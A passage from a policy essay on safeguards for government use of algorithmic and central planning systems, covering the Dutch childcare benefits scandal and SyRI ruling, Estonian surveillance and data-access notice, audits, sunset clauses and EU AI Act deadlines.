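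A better algorithm alone wouldn't have prevented the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The first 300 families came under suspicion because of their childminding agency, and the ruinous repayment demands came from how the law was interpreted. The case also shows how appeals can fail. Thousands of parents had the right to appeal and many used it, but they lost because the court applied the same wrong rule to each of them.

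### The court that stopped SyRI

Another Dutch case went faster. SyRI (System Risk Indication) let public bodies link records on work, taxes, housing, debts and benefits to flag people who might be committing fraud. The authorities used it mainly in poor neighbourhoods. In 2018 several civil society groups and two well-known writers sued the state, and a trade union federation joined them. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The state didn't appeal, and SyRI ended.

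The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it. The main problem was that the state kept the risk model and its indicators secret, so neither the court nor the public could check whether the intrusion was justified. People might not even know that the system had flagged them.

The SyRI case probably succeeded faster largely because its plaintiffs challenged the whole system, while the parents had each disputed a single bill. A country with a central model therefore needs a rule that lets organisations challenge the model itself, without first finding someone who can prove it harmed them. Even then, a victory may not last. In 2024 the Dutch Senate approved a broader law on sharing data between public bodies, which critics nicknamed "Super SyRI".

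### Keeping a way back

Helbing points out that any system that classifies people makes errors, and that the errors become unfair if nobody can challenge and correct them. To challenge a decision, people need to be told about it and given the reasons. Under one Estonian proposal, people would learn that the Financial Intelligence Unit had looked at their bank account only five years later, according to ERR News' *Customers granted right to learn of FIU bank account access*. Earlier notice could warn a money launderer, but someone who learns of a mistake after five years may already have lost a loan or a job because of it.

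Estonia has enforced notice of data access in other cases. From October 2026, account holders were supposed to be able to see which investigators had requested their data. The police and the Internal Security Service hadn't connected to the tracking system in time, so the justice ministry cut off their access to the enforcement register, according to UA.News' *Estonia suspends police and Kapo access to Enforcement Register*. This safeguard worked because the agencies could not use the register until they complied.

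Appeals correct individual cases but are a poor measure of how often a system fails. Suppose an office makes 10,000 decisions and gets 1,000 of them wrong. If 5 percent of the people it wronged appeal and half of them win, the office reverses 25 decisions and may conclude that it is right 99.75 percent of the time. An independent auditor who checked 400 decisions at random would find about 40 errors, or roughly 10 percent. But audits take time. The National Audit Office's report on the Financial Intelligence Unit's database queries is due in the third quarter of 2027, according to ERR News' *National Audit Office to analyze Financial Intelligence Unit data requests*.

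A sunset clause makes a law expire unless the legislature renews it. Supporters must then win a vote to keep the law, but renewal can become routine. In 2001 the US Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005. It made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and kept extending the other two until 2020, when they lapsed. A sunset clause for a central model would be stronger if renewal required published results from regions that had operated without the model.

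A threat to drop the model would also be empty if the country couldn't run its colleges without it the next morning. A replacement needs data that another system can read, including records of past decisions and what every category means. Mahajan and Helbing call for open standards, which would help make the data readable. Staff also need to stay in practice, so a ministry could draw up its plans without the model for one month a year, as hospitals rehearse for computer failures. If the model improves results by 6 percent, this would give up about half a percent of the year's results, which seems reasonable for keeping the ability to stop using it.

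The last stage of correction, changing a system after courts have ruled against it, can be the hardest. Since 2008 Estonian law has required telephone companies to keep a year of data on every customer's communications. *Who's afraid of surveillance populists?* (Ginter, 2026) reports that the European Court of Justice struck down the directive behind such laws in 2014 and that Estonia's Supreme Court found the national rule unlawful in 2021. The law was still in force in November 2026. One practical obstacle, according to Rohtla's *Mass surveillance in Estonia 18 years and counting*, is that the companies don't separate data kept for business from data kept for the state, and they describe reconfiguring their systems as a major undertaking.

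Both writers criticize the policy, but in *Surveillance populism not proof of a surveillance society*, even Anvelt, a former justice minister who defends large-scale data analysis, concedes a decade of failure to fix the law. One minister could close the Financial Intelligence Unit's channel for bank statements, whereas ending the collection of telephone data takes a new law and changes to the companies' computers.

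### What EU law requires so far

The EU's AI Act covers several of these safeguards, but the most relevant part isn't in force. The Act has banned some uses, including social scoring, since February 2025. Since August 2026, people have also had a right to know when they are dealing with an AI system, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

The Act's stricter duties apply to "high-risk" systems and include logging, human oversight and risk management. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties because technical standards were late and national authorities weren't ready. For systems used in areas such as education, credit, policing and recruitment, the start moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. In *A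 Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who considers the Act too demanding, complains that the amendment delayed the duties without fixing the Act's faults.

A system already in use when the duties start is generally exempt from them unless its design changes significantly. Under the Act as passed in 2024, older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Until then, a ministry that improves an old system may have to meet duties it could avoid by leaving the system alone.

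The amendment also weakened the rule on staff knowledge. Organisations must still take measures to help their staff understand AI well enough, but they no longer have to "ensure" that staff do, according to Mondaq's *The EU AI Act*. However, the EU's AI Office gained powers to inspect premises and demand records from some suppliers.

It can also be unclear which systems count as high-risk. Estonia's Chamber of Commerce argued that the Financial Intelligence Unit's profiling probably does, and complained that nobody had assessed its impact. But the Act's introductory text says that such units' administrative analysis of money laundering should not count as high-risk law enforcement. A central planning model might not count as high-risk either, because the Act's list mostly covers decisions about individuals, such as who gets a college place or a benefit. For example, a model that recommended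 that a ministry close every textile course in the country would probably fall outside the list, because it would not decide any individual's application.

### What the safeguards cost

| Measure | Main cost | How to limit the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate records | Slower searches across agencies, more systems to maintain | Fast exchange with logged requests |
| Local authority | Unequal services, harm to neighbouring areas | National minimum standards |
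| Public deliberation | Time, and more influence for people who have time to take part | Participants chosen by lot |
| Reasons and appeal | Slower decisions, tips for fraudsters | Delayed notice where a judge agrees |
| Independent audit | Money, and another group with access to sensitive data | Random samples |
| Sunset clauses | Uncertainty for staff and suppliers | Long notice and a tested replacement |
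| Portable data and trained staff | Duplicate skills and equipment | Short, regular exercises |

Some of this duplication is intentional. A second team that can plan a college budget looks wasteful every year the model works. A government should therefore spend the most on duplication where a mistake would be hard to notice or undo.

### Where a centre should still decide

Central control is still better where local decisions directly interfere with one another and there is no time to negotiate. On a power grid, for example, a town that chose its own frequency could black out its neighbours. The results of the grid operator's decisions are also visible almost at once, so people soon notice a bad rule.

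A centre also has an advantage when a threat, such as a disease outbreak or stolen money in 14 banks, moves between places faster than they can exchange information. Anvelt describes two deserters from a Russian naval academy who committed robberies and killings across Estonia. The police had their fingerprints and some DNA but no earlier records to match them with. Anvelt argues that investigators in such cases need to look for patterns in large amounts of data. This supports a central search with a limited purpose, but it doesn't require one system that also plans schools and hospitals.

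National rules should also set the minimum that every region must provide, because children can't choose where they are born. The same rules should set common formats and how local experiments are measured. They should also protect the right to appeal, because a region that could abolish appeals could hide its mistakes.

Central control is hardest to justify where people disagree about the goal, conditions differ from place to place, and bad results take years to appear. All three are true of choosing which courses to fund. A national office can still publish forecasts of demand for welders and textile repairers, but colleges and regions should be able to reject its advice and fund other courses.

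Emergencies are the hardest to classify, because a central command may save lives in the first week but still be in charge five years later. A parliament can grant emergency powers for a few weeks at a time, require a larger majority for each renewal, and keep local offices open in the meantime.
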